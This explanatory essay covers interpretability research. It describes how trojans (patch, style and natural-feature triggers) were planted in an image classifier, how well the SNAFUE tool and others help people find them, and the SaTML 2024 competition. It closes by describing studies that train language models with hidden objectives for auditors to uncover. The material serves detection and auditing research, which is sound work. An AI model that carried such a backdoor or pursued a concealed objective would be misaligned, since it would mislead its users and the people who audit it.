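The researchers took a ResNet-50 and trained it for two more passes through ImageNet, with a small share of the pictures or labels altered. They planted four trojans of each of three types:

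- **Patch trojans.** They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into one training image in 3,000 and changed the label. The network learned to classify almost anything with the emoji in it as a bullfrog.
- **Style trojans.** They redrew whole images in the texture of something else, such as jellybeans or elephant skin, and again changed the label.
- **Natural feature trojans.** They left the images alone, found photographs that already contained an object such as a fork, and relabelled those as "cicada".

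Half of the patch and style trojans work on only one source class. For example, a strawberry makes the network mistake a red wolf for a goose but should have no such effect on other animals. To teach the network this distinction, the researchers also pasted strawberries into pictures of other classes and kept the correct labels.

The patch trojans changed the network's prediction to the target class 92% to 98% of the time, and the style trojans did so 82% to 100% of the time. The natural feature trojans worked only 31% to 43% of the time, but they are probably the most realistic, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

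### What people could identify

Casper and colleagues compared nine tools, each of which supplied ten images per trojan. They showed each tool's images to a group of 100 people and asked which of eight options the images resembled. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were moderately tempting, such as a muffin, a croissant and a cupcake for the donut trojan. A tenth group of 100 people saw the images from all nine tools.

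The table shows the share of people who chose the right trigger, averaged over the four trojans of each type and over all twelve. It leaves out four weaker tools, whose overall averages were between 12% and 24%.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patches, 2021 method | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Synthetic patches from a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
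| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images made to excite the target class's output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches made by optimising pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

SNAFUE came third of the nine tools, and none of them helped people succeed more than half the time. The test used only twelve trojans, so the order of the top four could easily change if another twelve were tested.

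SNAFUE finds its photographs using synthetic patches similar to those of the 2021 method, but people did better with the 2021 patches than with the photographs on ten of the twelve trojans. This counts against one of the arguments for using photographs, that people often can't describe synthesised images. However, people in the test picked from eight options, which is easier than describing an image. A blurry red blob may be enough to pick "apple" from those options, but an engineer looking for an unknown bug has no list to pick from.

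SNAFUE fell behind mostly on the patch trojans. Missing pictures in its pool may be part of the reason, but they can't be the whole explanation. The main experiment apparently left the real triggers out of the pool. When Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers in a separate run, SNAFUE returned the real trigger among its ten images in only two of the four cases. The pool also contained pictures of strawberries and clownfish, since ImageNet has classes for both (it calls clownfish "anemone fish"), yet 67% of people identified the clownfish from SNAFUE's images and only 9% identified the strawberry. The strawberry trojan may have been harder to find because it works on a single source class, and the 2021 method did about as badly on it.

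Every tool failed on the style trojans, and the few respectable scores are hard to trust. For the jellybean trojan, 45% of people chose correctly after seeing images from the tool TABOR, although those images were essentially noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that people choosing between eight options from useless images don't choose at random, and that the noise happened to look most like jellybeans. The same effect can also push scores below chance. None of the 100 people who saw SNAFUE's images for that trojan chose correctly, though random guessing would have given about twelve correct answers.

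The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For SNAFUE, CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was 7%, worse than chance. On the apple trojan, 97% of people were right, while CLIP's confidence in the right answer was only 10%. One likely reason is that CLIP scored each of the ten photographs separately and the researchers averaged the results, whereas people could look for what the photographs had in common, as SNAFUE requires.

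The benchmark also covered 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. The researchers gave these tools images that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether they highlighted it. Only one tool, which covers up parts of the image and measures how the answer changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. SNAFUE and its relatives had a harder task, since they had no examples of the trigger to work from, so their results look better by comparison.

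Casper and colleagues cautioned that real bugs may be much harder to find than trojans, because networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. They also doubted that failing the benchmark was strong evidence against a tool.

### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more natural feature trojans. The researchers kept their triggers secret and used them in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The rules on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page let entrants find the triggers "by any means necessary" and make one guess for each. Entrants had no list of options to choose from, so the task was closer to real debugging than the surveys were.

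There were five entries. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, list all the guesses, including those of Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used SNAFUE:

| Target class | Secret trigger | Guess made with SNAFUE | Entries that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | 5 of 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | Barrel | 3 of 5 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | White dog | 4 of 5 |
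| Punching bag | Potted plant | Boxing gloves | 3 of 5 |

Nguyen got one right, and the other four entries each got three or four. Two of his wrong guesses probably happened because SNAFUE returned pictures related to the target class that its filter failed to remove, as it did with the African elephants. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. This is an inference from the guesses, and it doesn't explain the white dog.

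Both entries that found all four triggers got around this problem by comparing the trojaned network with a clean one. Angus Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, estimates how much any named concept raises a network's confidence in a class. Nicolson ran it on the trojaned network and an ordinary ImageNet network, and kept the concepts that mattered much more to the trojaned one. If barrels raise both networks' confidence in "drum", this removes them but keeps carrots, which matter much more to the trojaned network. In the other entry, Yun and colleagues retrained an image generator to make patches.

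SNAFUE does not compare the network with one that lacks the flaw, and doing so might well improve its results on trojans. It would help less with ordinary mistakes, because an engineer looking for a flaw that came from the training photographs usually has no copy of the network without it. Another network trained on the same photographs may have the same flaw.

The competition was not a controlled comparison of methods. The entrants differed in skill and effort, they could use anything they liked, and there were only four triggers. The other four entries were new methods run by their inventors, while Nguyen used a published tool. His result is only weak evidence that SNAFUE is worse than the alternatives, though it fits a weakness its authors had already described.

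In the other part of the competition, entrants tried to beat the benchmark's best score, 49% for all nine tools together. Yun and colleagues set a new record. Casper and colleagues concluded that various methods could now help people find all the patch and natural feature trojans, but that style trojans remained hard to find.

### Attacks, toolboxes and real systems

Casper argued for this kind of testing in blog posts in early 2023. He considered research on adversarial examples inseparable from research on interpretability. Using an interpretability tool to design an attack tests the tool, and people can learn about a network from an attack they can describe. Networks trained to resist attacks also tend to be easier to interpret.

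Casper also concluded from the experiments on near-invisible patterns that people might never fully understand an ordinary network in intuitive terms. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because one researcher made perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way, and these seemed to carry almost no useful information. They look like plain bugs, although they appeared only because the researcher deliberately searched for them. If Casper is right, SNAFUE cannot find everything a network relies on, because some of it will not correspond to anything a person could recognise in a photograph.

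Casper recommended that the field build a toolbox and give up on finding a "silver bullet". He thought the best tools would be automatic, need few resources and be proven on engineering tasks. He called the trojan benchmark an excellent example of several tools together beating each one alone. The published figures support this only weakly, since the combination's lead over the best single tool, 49% to 47%, was not statistically significant.

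Casper thought a test on a real system was the only thing better than a good benchmark. Researchers who look for problems in deployed systems can't pick a convenient bug beforehand, and their tools have to compete with whatever else engineers might use. He also hoped that finding such problems would attract regulators' attention and lead to mandatory audits, which would catch some harms and slow risky releases. SNAFUE's clothing and traffic experiment was only a small step toward testing real systems.

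### The argument over sparse autoencoders

By 2024 much of the attention in interpretability had moved to language models and sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to split a larger network's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing one recognisable concept. On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve. The paper came out on 21 May, and he responded the same day in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024).

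In his assessment, the paper fulfilled the first three predictions and none of the other seven. He scored it by adding 1 − *p* for each prediction that came true and subtracting *p* for each that didn't, where *p* was the probability he had given. The total was −0.74. This score equals the number of predictions that came true minus the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected about 3.7 to come true. Three did, which is a fairly small shortfall, and they included every prediction he had rated above 50%.

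Casper called the experiments brilliant but thought that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples and hadn't shown that its tools could compete with other methods on practical tasks. He had begun to wonder whether "safety washing" explained the research better than practical safety work did. He thought the publicity had consequences, and pointed to a policy memo whose authors claimed that AI developers had solved the "black box" problem.

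Readers disagreed with parts of this. One replied that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz was responsible for the memo's claim, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much remained unsolved. Casper called such points basically fair but still thought headlines about "interpretable features" had contributed to the misunderstanding. Another reader argued that knowing whether the technique works on large models was important, and that few people outside Anthropic could test this.

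A third asked why Anthropic's success in steering a model's behaviour didn't count as practical. Casper answered that Anthropic's researchers should have chosen a set of changes beforehand and then tried to make them with sparse autoencoders, and that they hadn't compared the results with other ways of changing a model. The trojan benchmark had met both demands for image classifiers, because its researchers chose the bugs before running the tools and ran nine tools on the same bugs. Casper's standard seems reasonable for a claim of usefulness, though it is demanding for a paper mainly about whether a technique scales.

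### Five tiers

In October 2024 Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. **Pontification.** Researchers assert that they have interpreted a network, without testing the interpretation.
2. **Basic science.** They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. **Streetlight or toy demonstrations.** They do a useful kind of task, but in a simplified setting or one chosen to suit the tool.
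4. **Useful engineering.** They show convincingly that the tool does a useful task better than other techniques can.
5. **Net safety benefit.** They show that the tool reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more powerful.

He thought research had barely reached the fourth tier. His example was a study in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players. He put several recent projects high in the third tier, including one that removed a known gender bias from a small language model. He did not place SNAFUE on the scale.

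Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, had argued to Casper that another line of work might already belong in the fourth tier. Experiments on how networks represent information had inspired representation finetuning, a method for adapting a model by changing its internal activity. Casper found the point useful but wasn't convinced, because the method drew mostly conceptual inspiration from interpretability rather than a specific discovery about how some network works. If inspiration counts when judging basic research, interpretability has probably been more useful than its critics admit, but it becomes hard to tell which useful methods it contributed to.

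Casper was nevertheless optimistic about what would come next. Neel Nanda had set up a prediction market on whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat other techniques on a practical task within about a year, and Casper thought the market's 63% probability was surprisingly low. He also made eight new predictions about the next major paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that a good result on any one of the eight would probably be enough for a paper, and advised him to predict what would happen by a fixed date. Casper agreed that this was a good point.

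The same post contains the clearest change in his thinking. He wrote that he sometimes wondered whether he should have worried less about interpretability failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded. He expected useful tools to favour defenders, because removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But companies could also use the tools to make models more capable, and he had little confidence that companies would use them only for good or that outsiders could check. In 2023 he had already urged researchers to judge their work by how much it improved safety relative to capabilities, but he now thought it more likely that the tools would soon be useful enough for this to matter.

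Casper published the next instalment, "EIS XV: A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability", on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2025, under the username scasper.

### Planted bugs in language models

Nanda's team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering, but not everyone has followed. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between Nanda's pragmatic approach and the ambitious one that Leo Gao defends, which aims to understand networks completely from the bottom up. The post credits the pragmatic side with recognising that research has to be grounded in behaviour and data, but says both approaches are missing something. Orgad and colleagues see the main problem as a lack of good evaluation criteria, not of new methods.

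Researchers have also applied the idea of planted bugs to language models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, from March 2025, they trained a model to pursue an objective they had chosen, then asked teams of auditors to discover it. As with the trojans, they needed a known objective to judge whether the auditors were right.

Anthropic's *AuditBench* extends this to 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates the models with 13 sets of tools. The most effective tools overall use a second model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation and examine its answers, without looking inside it. Tools that do look inside can help, but mainly with the easier models. Some tools produce accurate evidence when tested alone but don't make the agent more successful, because it neglects them, can't tell useful evidence from noise, or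 fails to turn the evidence into a correct hypothesis. A SNAFUE user similarly has to guess the cause correctly from ten photographs.
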